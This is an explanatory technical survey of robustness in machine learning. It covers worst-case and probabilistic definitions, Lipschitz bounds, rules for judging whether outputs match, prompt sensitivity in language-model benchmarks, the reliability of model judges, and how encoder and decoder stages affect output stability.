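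Zhang, Wang and colleagues take the opposite view in *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of training methods for robustness. They argue that a classifier that keeps a wrong label is "robustly wrong" and deserves no credit, so they measure resistance to random noise only on images that the classifier labelled correctly before the noise was added. This excludes stable mistakes from the score, but a classifier that gives every image the same label still scores 100%, even though it labels only about one in ten CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under either approach, the robustness score means little without the ordinary accuracy next to it.

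### From every change to most changes

All three definitions so far depend on whether any allowed change causes a failure. Probabilistic robustness instead measures how often an allowed change drawn at random causes one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as robustness "to most rather than to all perturbations".

If each input in the example on the line moves by a random amount, uniform between −0.2 and 0.2, an input right next to the threshold at 0.5 crosses it half the time, and one 0.2 away never does. Averaged over all inputs, the prediction changes in 5% of cases, compared with 20% in the worst case. The corrupted-instance and error-region figures both fall to 25%, the same as the ordinary error. A tester could also set a tolerance for each input, for example by failing only inputs whose prediction changes in more than 10% of random moves. Then 16%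 of inputs fail, which is close to the worst-case figure.

Robustness to random changes, like worst-case robustness, can be judged against either the true label or the classifier's original prediction. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) define probabilistic robustness as the probability that the original true label still outscores every other label after a random change. This is a corrupted-instance definition. The formula in *PRBench* also uses the true label, although the accompanying text describes a prediction that "remains unchanged". The two readings agree there because the benchmark excludes images that the classifier initially misclassified.

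A classifier's score can change greatly when it has to be right on most nearby inputs instead of all of them. One benchmark includes a standard CIFAR-10 classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 94.85%. Its accuracy falls to 0.0% under a strong set of attacks, but under random noise of radius 0.03 it keeps the right label 97.64% of the time. The attack score covers all test images, while the noise score covers only those the classifier labelled correctly at first. Converted to cover all test images, the noise score is about 92.6%, so this difference explains very little of the gap.

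Mistakes on unchanged images matter more when comparing classifiers. One classifier in the benchmark was trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. It scores 46.34% under attack and 99.63% under noise, so it looks better than the standard classifier on both. However, the noise score counts only images it classifies correctly without noise, and its ordinary accuracy is only 83.83%. Over all images, ignoring any mistakes that the noise corrects, it is right about 83.5% of the time under noise of radius 0.03, compared with 92.6% for the standard classifier. At a radius of 0.12, the adversarially trained classifier does better, with about 79.5% against 44.6%. The standard classifier is probably the better choice for a camera with slight sensor noise, unless attacks are also a concern.

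### Bounding the rate of change

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, use "probabilistic robustness" for something different. They draw both inputs from the distribution that the system meets in practice, rather than adding noise to one of them, and they consider only pairs that lie close together. They also replace the demand for equal outputs with a limit on how fast the output may change:

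$$\Pr_{x,x'\sim D}\Big(\|f(x')-f(x)\|\le k\,\|x'-x\|\ \Big|\ \|x'-x\|\le\delta\Big)\ge 1-\epsilon$$

Here *D* is the distribution of inputs, *f(x)* is the network's output, *δ* is the largest distance at which two inputs count as close, and *ε* is the tolerated share of violations. The condition inside the brackets is a Lipschitz bound, which means the output moves at most *k* times as far as the input.

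They consider it too strong to require that every pair of close inputs get the same label. On a connected range of inputs, no useful classifier can meet this requirement. In the example, ten steps of 0.2 lead from −1 to 1, so if no step may change the label, −1 and 1 must get the same label.

A Lipschitz bound applies to a classifier's scores rather than its labels, because a label can jump from 0 to 1 over an arbitrarily small change in the input. Suppose the classifier computes the score *x* − 0.5 and outputs 1 if the score is at least zero. The score changes as fast as the input, so the Lipschitz constant *k* is 1. The input 0.9 has a score of 0.4, so it would have to move by more than 0.4 for its label to change. In general, if the score is a distance *m* from its threshold and changes at a rate of at most *k*, no input change smaller than *m*/*k* can change the label.

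The value of *k* alone does not measure how stable the labels are. Scaling up every score raises *k* without changing any label, as with the neuron whose threshold was 0, and an input next to the threshold can still change sides however small *k* is. The bound is more informative when the output is a quantity, such as the estimated distance to a stop sign, where a small error may do no harm and a large one may matter a great deal. Bounds for successive parts of a system can also be multiplied together. For texts and programs, someone first has to define the distance between two outputs.

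### Counting lost performance

Software engineers often define robustness more broadly. In *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of 144 papers, Zhang, Harman and colleagues start from a standard engineering definition, which asks how well a system functions under invalid inputs or stressful conditions. They turn it into a difference:

$$r=E(S)-E(\delta(S))$$

*E(S)* is the probability that the system *S* gives a correct answer, and *δ(S)* is the same system after a disturbance to any of its components, including the training data, the learning program and the underlying software library. If accuracy drops from 92% to 90% after an engineer switches to another library, the difference *r* is two percentage points. A smaller *r* means a more robust system. The definitions above don't cover this case because they all require a changed input.

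The same survey defines "local adversarial robustness" by prediction change, so a system can be robust in one of the survey's senses but not the other. In the example on the line, when inputs move at random by up to 0.2, the classifier's accuracy is 75% before and after, whichever true label one uses, and *r* is zero. Yet 5% of its predictions change. Judged by the original true labels, half of those changes turn right answers into wrong ones and the other half do the reverse, so they cancel out. If the predictions were diagnoses, one patient in forty would go from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one.

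## When do two texts, images or programs count as the same output?

Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, describe robustness as the degree to which an output "remains stable or correct" when the input changes. Testing stability or correctness usually requires a rule for when two answers match, and several such rules exist for texts, images and programs. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings but the same answer.

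### Four rules of sameness

The strictest rule counts two outputs as the same only if they are identical strings. Testers often loosen it slightly. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) ignores capitalization and spaces at either end, but still counts "50 years" and "fifty years" as different.

Another rule counts two outputs as the same if the distance between them is within a set tolerance. For short texts, a common measure is word overlap, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. "50 years" and "fifty years" score 0.5, while "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" score 0.89, so any threshold that accepts the first pair also accepts the second. Pixel distance has a similar weakness. Shifting a checkerboard of one-pixel squares sideways by one pixel switches every pixel between black and white, but the picture looks the same.

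How robust a system appears can depend on how much difference between outputs is tolerated. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a language model rated how exposed 1,000 work tasks are to automation, using an original prompt and three rewordings. Between 84% and 89% of tasks kept the same yes-or-no label, but 96% to 98% stayed within one step of their original exposure level.

A third rule counts two outputs as the same if they have the same meaning, which usually takes a person or another language model to decide. In practice, this rule often allows small differences as well. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses a grading instruction for science questions that accepts not only an equivalent formula or another name for the same compound, but also 6.69 in place of 6.7.

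Under the last rule, only the result on a task test matters. Two programs count as the same if they pass the same tests, and two driving plans count as the same if the car stops at the line under both. This rule is often the closest to what the user needs, but its reliability depends on the quality of the test.

### One program rewritten two ways

Suppose a user asks a model for a program that averages a list of numbers, and the model writes this:

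```python
def mean(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

When the user rewords the request, the model might write a loop instead:

```python
def mean(xs):
    total = 0
    for x in xs:
        total = total + x
    return total / len(xs)
```

Or it might write the first version with one extra character:

```python
def mean(xs):
    return sum(xs) // len(xs)
```

In Python, dividing with a double slash rounds the result down, so a program that computes averages this way returns 1 instead of 1.5 for 1 and 2. The program would still pass if the only test were whether the average of 2, 4 and 6 is 4.

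| Rule | Loop | Double slash |
|---|---|---|
| Identical strings | different | different |
| At most three characters changed | different | same |
| Same result for every list of whole numbers | same | different |
| Same result on the task test | same | same |

Each rule gives a different pair of results. The distance rule accepts the program with the bug and rejects the one without it. A second test on the numbers 1 and 2 would catch the bug, but no finite set of tests covers every list.

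The third row covers only whole numbers because comparing decimals again requires choosing a tolerance. When adding ten copies of 0.1, recent versions of Python return 1.0 with `sum` but 0.9999999999999999 with the loop, because `sum` now corrects for rounding errors. Whether the two programs still have the same meaning depends on whether a difference that small matters to the people using them.

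### When outputs are drawn at random

Comparing one output from before a disturbance with one from after it can mislead if the system samples its outputs at random. In the Python exam question from earlier, the model gave the four letters probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, so two random draws for the same wording agree 33% of the time. A tester who reworded the question and saw a different letter in 67% of pairs would have found no evidence that the rewording mattered.

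The tester should compare the two probability distributions instead. If *p(y)* and *q(y)* are the probabilities of output *y* before and after the disturbance, one common distance is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_y |p(y)-q(y)|$$

Raising the score of answer C by 0.2 leaves B as the greedy choice but changes the probabilities to about 0.41, 0.37, 0.14 and 0.08, a distance of about 0.05 from the original probabilities. Whichever answers a grader accepts, the share of accepted answers can therefore change by at most about five percentage points.

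Long texts have too many possible versions to list. A tester can run each prompt many times, group the replies with one of the four rules, and compare how often each group occurs. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, use the model's own probabilities instead. They take *N* prompts with the same intent and the response $y_j$ that the model gives to each prompt $x_j$, and then compute

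$$\psi=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{L_j}\left|\log\frac{P(y_j\mid x_i)}{P(y_j\mid x_j)}\right|$$

where $L_j$ is the number of tokens in the response. The index shows how much the probability of a response changes when another prompt replaces the one that produced it. If a ten-token response has a log-probability of −5 under its own prompt and −8 under another, that pair contributes 3/10, or 0.3.

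The index can be computed without a correct answer, and it can detect a change even if every prompt produces the same text. But it treats outputs as strings, so two prompts that lead to the same answer in different words can still get a high score, as Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge.

Testers who cannot see the probabilities can run the same prompt several times to see how much the output varies without any disturbance. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* with language models that grade other models' outputs. They measured agreement with κ (kappa), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Over five identical runs, κ was 0.89 with almost no randomness in word choice and 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7, which makes word choice more random.

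### Robustness relative to a metric

Almost any disturbance will change a long output program somewhere. In *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs*, Ackerman, Ibraheem and colleagues (2025) therefore compare measurements of the output rather than the output itself. Their system uses a language model to translate COBOL, an old programming language still common in finance and government, into Java.

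Let *X* be a piece of COBOL code, *Δ* a disturbance that leaves the code's function unchanged, *f* the translation system and *μ* a metric, such as whether the Java code compiles. The system fails to be robust on this metric if

$$\mu\big(f(\Delta(X))\big)\neq\mu\big(f(X)\big)$$

If the metric changes, the translation must have changed, but the translation can change without affecting the metric. The three averaging programs above all pass the single task test, so a metric based on that test would be the same for all three.

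Inferring a changed output from a changed metric also assumes that the metric always gives the same value for the same translation. This may not be true of one of the study's twelve metrics, which records whether a language model rates the translation's quality at least 5 out of 7. Because of the cut-off, this metric changes when the rating falls from 5 to 4 but not when it falls from 7 to 5.

Ackerman and colleagues made nine variants of each of 22 COBOL passages, for example by changing spaces, line breaks, comments or variable names. On average, about 29% of these changes altered the result on at least one of the twelve yes-or-no metrics. Renaming variables had the largest effect, especially when the new names were gibberish. Changes to spacing, line breaks and capital letters came next. Most of these are easy to standardise before translation, which would probably make the system more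 robust without changing the model.

The 29% figure depends on the choice of metrics, because adding a metric can raise the share of disturbances that change at least one metric but never lower it. The figure also includes improvements. For example, moving the full stop at the end of a COBOL sentence onto a new line often turned unparseable Java translations into parseable ones, although code that parses may still be a bad translation.

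### "Flaw or Artifact?"

A model may look fragile only because its grader is too rigid. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about language models, which many earlier studies had found to be very sensitive to the wording of a prompt.

The experiment covered seven models and six benchmarks. Four models were open, with seven to nine billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen-2, Gemma-2 and Ministral), and three were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Each benchmark had 12 prompt templates, which asked the same questions with different instructions and layouts. For instance, one multiple-choice template labelled the options A to D and another 1 to 4. All models used greedy decoding, so random sampling could not explain differences between templates.

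Hua and colleagues then graded the models in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the traditional method was log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options without using a written reply. The other method used Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, giving it the question, the reference answer and the written reply to determine whether the reply matched the reference.

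On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% (chance level) to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard deviation was 0.005 when the model judge scored the answers.

The ranking of the models also varied less between templates. The rank correlation in the table is 1 if the models rank in the same order under two templates, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. With four models, swapping two adjacent models lowers it from 1 to 0.8. For the last column, human raters checked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

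| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rule-based grading | Rank correlation, model judge | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | not available | 0.81 | 88% |

The first three rows compare the four open models. Hua and colleagues report higher figures for the model judge when all seven models are included, such as 0.90 on GPQA Diamond, but they had no log-likelihood scores for the commercial models.

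In the MATH row, the rule-based grader simplifies expressions and checks whether they are mathematically equivalent. It gives nearly the same rank correlation as the model judge, so a grader doesn't have to be a language model to give steady results, as long as it can recognise the same answer in different forms.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation, and two of their checks support this. Results on ARC-Challenge were almost the same with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The effect also appeared in older models, so it was not due only to newer models being steadier. For Llama-2, the standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.02.

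In the multiple-choice tests, however, switching to the model judge also changed what was graded, from option scores to written replies. The fall from 0.28 to 0.005 shows that Gemma-2's written answers were steadier than its option scores. The option scores still changed, which matters to anyone whose software relies on them.

### The sensitivity that remains

The human ratings are the best evidence that some of the sensitivity is real. Across all six benchmarks, 27% of questions had answers that were correct under some of the 12 templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48%.

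Rating mistakes could inflate these figures, since one wrong verdict among twelve makes a stable question look unstable. If raters misjudged 5% of answers at random, 46% of perfectly stable questions would look unstable (1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46). But on GPQA Diamond, the raters' majority verdict and the model judge had a κ of 0.98, so they disagreed on only about 1% of answers. Random mistakes at that rate would make about 11% of stable questions look unstable, far fewer than 48%. Unclear replies may account for some of the rest, because raters were told to mark ambiguous answers as wrong.

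Accuracy can stay steady even if many individual answers change, as with the diagnoses in the previous section. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested this with 13 models on two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They reworded the questions rather than the templates around them, and discarded rewordings that failed two checks for equal meaning. They used deterministic decoding and a grader that treats 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer.

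Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than five percentage points, but for up to 47% of questions, a model's answers to the different wordings did not all get the same grade. Many grades could change even when accuracy did not. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model, had the same accuracy on TruthfulQA whether Faghih and colleagues graded its answers to the original questions or took the majority grade across all wordings, but the two grades differed for 23% of questions. Stronger models' grades changed less. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1's two grades differed for only 3% of questions, though 15% had at least one conflicting grade.

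The artifact explanation is therefore more convincing for benchmark averages than for individual answers. A company choosing between models may care mainly about the average, but a user who asks a question once, in one wording, depends on the individual answer.

Results on newer models are mixed. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 still lose accuracy after changes that preserve meaning, such as typos. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on a law school admission test under three kinds of prompt, and their accuracy was statistically equivalent across prompts to within two percentage points. The small models in that study also showed no significant difference, but their results varied too much to establish equivalence, so they may still be sensitive to the prompt. The strong models also had little room to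 vary, because a model that scores 98% under each of two prompts can change between right and wrong on at most 4% of the questions.

Scores vary much more when a task has no single right answer. *AlienBench* (2026) measures the novelty of creatures that models invent. GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.1 to 5.1 across six wordings of the request. It scored below Claude Opus 5.5 with the original wording but above it with two of the five rewordings. Each average covers only ten responses, so chance may explain some of the spread.

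A change of format can also have a large effect. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) turned multiple-choice questions into true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. Before further training, the model GLM4-9B answered correctly in all four formats for only 12% of the items. Grading errors are unlikely to explain much of this low figure, since the automatic grades matched human verdicts on about 95% of a sample. But the formats differ in difficulty, since a guess is right half the time on a true-or-false question and almost never on an open one.

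### Errors and instability in the grader

A steady score does not prove that the judge is accurate. A judge that accepted every reply would give a standard deviation of zero across prompts. Hua and colleagues could rule this out because they had human ratings. Their judge agreed closely with the raters overall (κ = 0.92), but less so on NarrativeQA (κ = 0.67), where the raters also agreed less with one another.

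An accurate judge can still miss real differences if it marks replies only as right or wrong. A model that gives a different wrong answer to every rewording then looks as stable as one that always gives the same wrong answer. Faghih and colleagues found more variation in the mathematical answers when they counted each wrong number separately.

A language-model judge's accuracy depends heavily on the information it is given. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), Claude Opus graded 4,530 answers about solar-cell materials with access to the reference answers, and 99.4% of its verdicts were right. Two smaller judges reached 88% and 85%. The judges did far worse without the reference answers.

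A reference answer can also introduce errors. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge with reference answers wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers but wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) also tended to be too strict, wrongly rejecting 10.8% of a model's legal answers and wrongly accepting 0.9%. Some of the rejected answers were accurate but short on detail, so under such a judge, a prompt that leads to shorter replies could make the model appear less accurate even if it still gets the law right. Other judges are too lenient. In *RUMBA* (2026), 77% of one judge's errors that affected the verdict were overestimates, compared with 36% for another.

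Rewording a model judge's instructions can also change its verdicts. When Subasic and colleagues gave judges five versions of the same instructions for grading correctness, the average agreement (κ) between versions was 0.47, compared with 0.89 for identical reruns. Agreement between versions ranged from 0.20 for one judge model to 0.85 for another. On a set of reading questions, rewording the judge's prompt changed the ranking positions of the models being graded in 43% of comparisons, even though their answers had not changed.

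Judges agreed closely on ARC-Challenge, and the difference is probably due in large part to the tasks. The ARC-Challenge judge only had to decide whether a reply chose the same option as the reference, whereas Subasic and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 5, which leaves more room for interpretation.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) distinguishes between changing the prompt that produces the replies, which tests the model's behaviour, and changing the judge's prompt, which tests what the paper calls "our measurement instrument". To test the model's robustness, a tester can reword the model's prompt while keeping the judge's prompt fixed. The tester can then measure the judge's contribution by regrading the same saved replies with reworded judge instructions.

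Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote among several judges corrects fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one judge made in grading answers to health questions. Three language models judged the same cases, and 56% of their verdicts repeated the error, about twice the 27.5% expected if the judges erred independently.

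## Why can the same representation give a stable output and an unstable one?

The same representation can give a stable output with one decoder and an unstable one with another, because decoders can respond differently to the same shift. Suppose rain on a camera lens slightly shifts an encoder's representation of a stop sign. One decoder may still output "stop sign" while another, given the same shifted representation, outputs "speed limit". Whether a decoder's output changes depends on the size of the shift, how strongly the decoder responds to shifts in that direction, and how close the original representation was to the point where that decoder's output changes.

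### Merging without splitting

A deterministic stage always gives the same output for the same input. Let *f* be the encoder, *g* a deterministic decoder, *x* the original input and *x′* the disturbed one. Then

$$f(x')=f(x)\ \Rightarrow\ g(f(x'))=g(f(x))$$

$$\Pr\big[g(f(x'))=g(f(x))\big]\ \ge\ \Pr\big[f(x')=f(x)\big]$$

The second line follows because every disturbance that leaves the representation unchanged also leaves the output unchanged. A deterministic stage can give the same result for different inputs but never different results for identical inputs, so adding such a stage never lowers exact stability.

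A classification layer often makes the output much more likely to stay exactly the same when the input changes. Almost any change to a photograph alters at least one number in its representation, but the layer assigns a whole region of representations to each label, so the label can still stay the same for most photographs.

The argument fails when the representations are only approximately the same. Suppose a tester accepts differences of up to 0.1 in both the representation and the output. If the decoder multiplies its input by 20, a difference of 0.1 in the representation becomes a difference of 2 in the output, which the tester rejects. By this rule, the output is less stable than the representation.

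The argument can also fail if the later stage makes random draws or has a memory. Two random draws from the same representation can differ, though the argument still works if a tester compares probability distributions instead of single outputs. A tracker that stores earlier images can also give different outputs for the same representation.

The same is not true of correctness. A final stage that ignores its input, like the X-ray program that always answers "no", discards whatever the earlier stages got right. An encoder that merges different inputs can also cause errors that no decoder can fix. If a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 5 produce identical representations, every deterministic decoder gives them the same label, which is wrong for at least one of them.

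### How gains multiply

For approximate sameness, we need to know how much each stage stretches differences. The gain of a stage is the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs. It is the smallest *k* that satisfies the Lipschitz bound described earlier. If the encoder has gain $K_f$ and the decoder has gain $K_g$, then

$$\|g(f(x'))-g(f(x))\|\ \le\ K_g\,\|f(x')-f(x)\|\ \le\ K_g K_f\,\|x'-x\|$$

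Suppose the output is the distance to a stop sign in metres, and a disturbance shifts the representation by 0.1. A decoder with a gain of 0.5 changes its estimate by at most 0.05 metres. A decoder with a gain of 20 may change it by as much as 2 metres. The same limits apply if the shift comes from noise that enters at the representation, because that noise passes only through the decoder.

The product of the encoder's and decoder's gains is only an upper bound on the overall gain, because the two may stretch different directions. Suppose the encoder multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the decoder multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each stage has a gain of 10, so the bound is 100, but the output equals the input, so the overall gain is 1.

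In a deep network, this slack can build up at every layer. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues capped the weights of language models so that they could calculate a bound for the whole network (*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, 2025). A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an uncapped model. To match the uncapped model, they had to let the bound grow to $10^{264}$. A bound that large gives no useful guarantee, and the network seemed to operate far below it. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 for the uncapped model.

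The bounds are more informative for small networks. Newhouse and colleagues compared two simple image classifiers that were both right on about 45% of undisturbed CIFAR-10 images. One had a bound of 15.2 and the other a bound of 7,618.8. The classifier with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy as attacks grew stronger, but the two were also trained with different algorithms, so the bound may not be the only reason.

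### The same noise through different image decoders

Retraining the decoder while keeping the encoder fixed makes the decoder's contribution easier to see. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) did this with an autoencoder in *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder*. An autoencoder has an encoder that turns an image into a representation and a decoder that turns the representation back into an image. The representation in their autoencoder has 768 numbers for each patch of 16 by 16 pixels.

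They added random noise to the representations and compared the decoded images with the originals. They tested the original decoder and two versions they had trained further on noisy representations. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. Higher values mean a closer match, and a drop of 10 decibels means the squared error is ten times as large.

| Decoder | No noise | Noise of 0.1 | Noise of 0.2 |
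|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.3 | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Further training with noise of 0.1 | 25.5 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| Further training with noise varying from 0 to 0.2 | 30.9 | 23.8 | 21.6 |

Noise of 0.1 multiplied the original decoder's squared error by about 29, but the last-row decoder's by only about 5. That robustness came with a squared error nearly 40% higher than the original's when there was no noise. The middle-row decoder degraded the least when the noise rose from 0 to 0.1, but largely because its images were already poor without noise.

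Liu and colleagues attribute the original decoder's sensitivity to directions in the representation space that real images never use. They illustrate this with points in a plane placed in a space of up to 128 dimensions. Their decoder recovers a point's position in the plane and adds a response, of adjustable strength, to movement in the other directions. A clean representation has no component in those directions, so the added response is zero at any strength, and a test on clean representations cannot tell the versions of the decoder apart. But when a generative model produced representations with small errors in those directions, the decoders with a strong response distorted the points badly.

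An image generator makes the same kind of error when it produces a new representation for the decoder. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) kept a pretrained encoder frozen and trained decoders with and without noise. They scored images by the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the statistics of a set of images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. Training with noise improved the score of generated images from 4.81 to 4.28, but worsened the score of reconstructed real images from 0.49 to 0.57.

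### When a label flips

A small shift in the representation always leaves a continuous output nearly unchanged if the decoder's gain is low. A label either stays the same or flips. A linear classification layer gives each label a score by multiplying the representation *z* by that label's weight vector and adding up the results. For two labels A and B with weight vectors $w_A$ and $w_B$, the margin of A over B is

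$$m=(w_A-w_B)\cdot z$$

If a disturbance shifts the representation by *d*, the margin changes by $(w_A-w_B)\cdot d$. The choice therefore flips from A to B when

$$-(w_A-w_B)\cdot d\ >\ m$$

Dividing both sides by the length of $w_A-w_B$ shows that the part of the shift pointing straight at the boundary between the labels must be longer than $m/\|w_A-w_B\|$. The rest of the shift runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect.

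Suppose two decoders receive the same representation of a stop sign, (0.5, 0.2). The first uses weights (3, 1) for "stop sign" and (1, 1) for "speed limit", so the weight vectors differ by (2, 0). The second uses (1, 3) and (1, 1), which differ by (0, 2). The table gives the margin of "stop sign" over "speed limit", and a negative margin means the label has flipped.

| Shift in the representation | Margin, first decoder | Margin, second decoder |
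|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| (0.1, −0.3) | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| (−0.6, 0) | −0.2 | 0.4 |

One shift flips only the second decoder's label, and the other flips only the first's. The representation is 0.5 from the first decoder's boundary and 0.2 from the second's, so the first decoder has the better worst-case guarantee. That decoder would still be the wrong choice if the expected disturbance mostly changed the first number.

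High gain alone does not make labels unstable. Scaling up all the weights also scales up the margin, as it did for the neuron whose threshold was 0, so we have to compare the margin with the size of the weights.

With more than two labels, every alternative label has its own boundary with the original one, and the output changes as soon as the shift crosses any of them. The same is true when a language model picks the highest-scoring token, where the alternatives are all the other tokens in the vocabulary.

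### A new decoder on a frozen representation

Developers often take a pretrained encoder, freeze it, and train only a linear layer for their own task. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved two bounds on how robust the resulting predictor is. The first is a condition under which no allowed disturbance *δ* can change the label *y*:

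$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|\ \le\ \min_{j\neq y}\frac{s_y-s_j}{\|w_y-w_j\|}$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of label *j*. This is the flip condition for the worst case, assuming the whole shift points toward the nearest boundary.

They tested the condition with two adversarially trained encoders, one trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and one on the larger ImageNet. On each encoder they trained linear layers for three new tasks. With the CIFAR-100 encoder and CIFAR-10 as the new task, they attacked images by changing each pixel by up to 8 of 255 steps. The condition held for 13.4% of test images, and the attack did not change the predicted label of any of them. But the predictor was right on 42.2% of all images under attack, so the condition did not account for most of the robustness.

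Even the 13.4% is not a strict guarantee, because Nern and colleagues used an attack to search for the largest shift in the representation, and an attack can miss the worst disturbance. A guarantee would need a proven upper limit on the shift.

The second bound covers the loss, the penalty for errors that training tries to reduce:

$$\text{average rise in loss}\ \le\ L(W)\cdot C\cdot\text{average largest shift in the representation}$$

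*C* limits how fast the loss can change with the scores. For the usual classification loss, *C* is 2 and *L(W)* is the length of the longest weight vector in the linear layer. In the CIFAR-10 example, *L(W)* was 4.4 and the average largest shift was 0.98, so the bound allows the loss to rise by about 8.6. The measured rise was 0.74. Across the six combinations of encoder and task, the bound was about 12 to 55 times the measured rise.

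The bound suggests that smaller weights in the linear layer should reduce the rise in loss. When Nern and colleagues penalised large weights in the CIFAR-10 example, with the same encoder, the longest weight vector shrank from 4.4 to 2.1 and the rise in loss fell from 0.74 to 0.46. However, this may not have prevented many predicted labels from changing, because shrinking every weight by the same factor can reduce the rise in loss without affecting any predicted label.

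Another experiment by Nern and colleagues gives better evidence that direction matters. They trained an encoder on drawings of simple shapes and attached four linear layers, which used the same representations to predict a shape's size, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. They attacked each layer separately and divided the rise in its error by the size of its weights. The results ranged from 1.20 for orientation to 3.32 for size, while the bound was 23.8 for all four. Since the division accounts for weight size, these differences must come largely from how far an attack could push the representation in the direction that each layer uses.

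Measuring only the shift in the representation leaves this out. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied six encoders from OpenAI and Meta under nine kinds of disturbance, such as blur and JPEG compression. Its main measure is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the representations of all tested versions of an image. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew, so the size of the shift is a useful predictor of accuracy.

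But the radius doesn't measure direction, since rotating the whole representation space leaves it unchanged. With one of OpenAI's encoders, defocus blur produced the largest average radius, but a blur that imitates frosted glass reduced the classifier's accuracy more (by 9.4 percentage points, against 8.3). Direction is one possible reason, and another is that the radius depends on an image's most extreme versions, while the accuracy is an average over all of them.

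These predictions also depend on the encoder staying frozen. When Nern and colleagues trained the CIFAR-100 encoder together with the new layer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 70.9% to 94.2%, but accuracy under attack fell from 42.2% to 3.9%. With the ImageNet encoder and a much weaker attack, training both parts together improved both accuracies. The shift measured before training could not have predicted either result, because training changed the encoder.

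### Autoencoders that add their own noise

A variational autoencoder adds random noise between its encoder and decoder. For each image, the encoder outputs an average representation and a standard deviation for each number in it. The system draws a random representation from the resulting bell-shaped distribution, and the decoder turns it into an image. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises distributions that differ too much from a standard bell curve. Reconstructions of the same image vary from run to run, so the output cannot be exactly stable even without a disturbance.

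Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, therefore define a weaker property. A model *F* is *r*-robust to a disturbance *δ* if

$$\Pr\big(\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|\le r\big)>\tfrac12$$

Under this definition, a stable output is more likely than not to stay within a distance *r*. For an autoencoder, this distance is measured from the reconstruction of the original image without noise. The definition doesn't require the output to be correct.

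Their main theorem gives a lower limit on *R*, the size of disturbance that the system tolerates:

$$R\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma_{\min}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J\|}$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest standard deviation that the encoder outputs, and $\|J\|$ measures how strongly the encoder's average representation responds to small changes in the image. The decoder affects the result through *p*, the probability that the reconstruction stays within *r* when there is no disturbance. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts this probability into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The formula leaves out terms that vanish for small disturbances, and it assumes that the disturbance changes only the average representation.

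The proof assumes the worst possible decoder, for which a flat boundary separates the representations with acceptable reconstructions from the rest. If a random draw has an acceptable reconstruction with probability *p*, the average representation lies $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations from the boundary. Changing the image moves the average by at most about $\|J\|$ times the size of the change. The system stops being *r*-robust when the average reaches the boundary.

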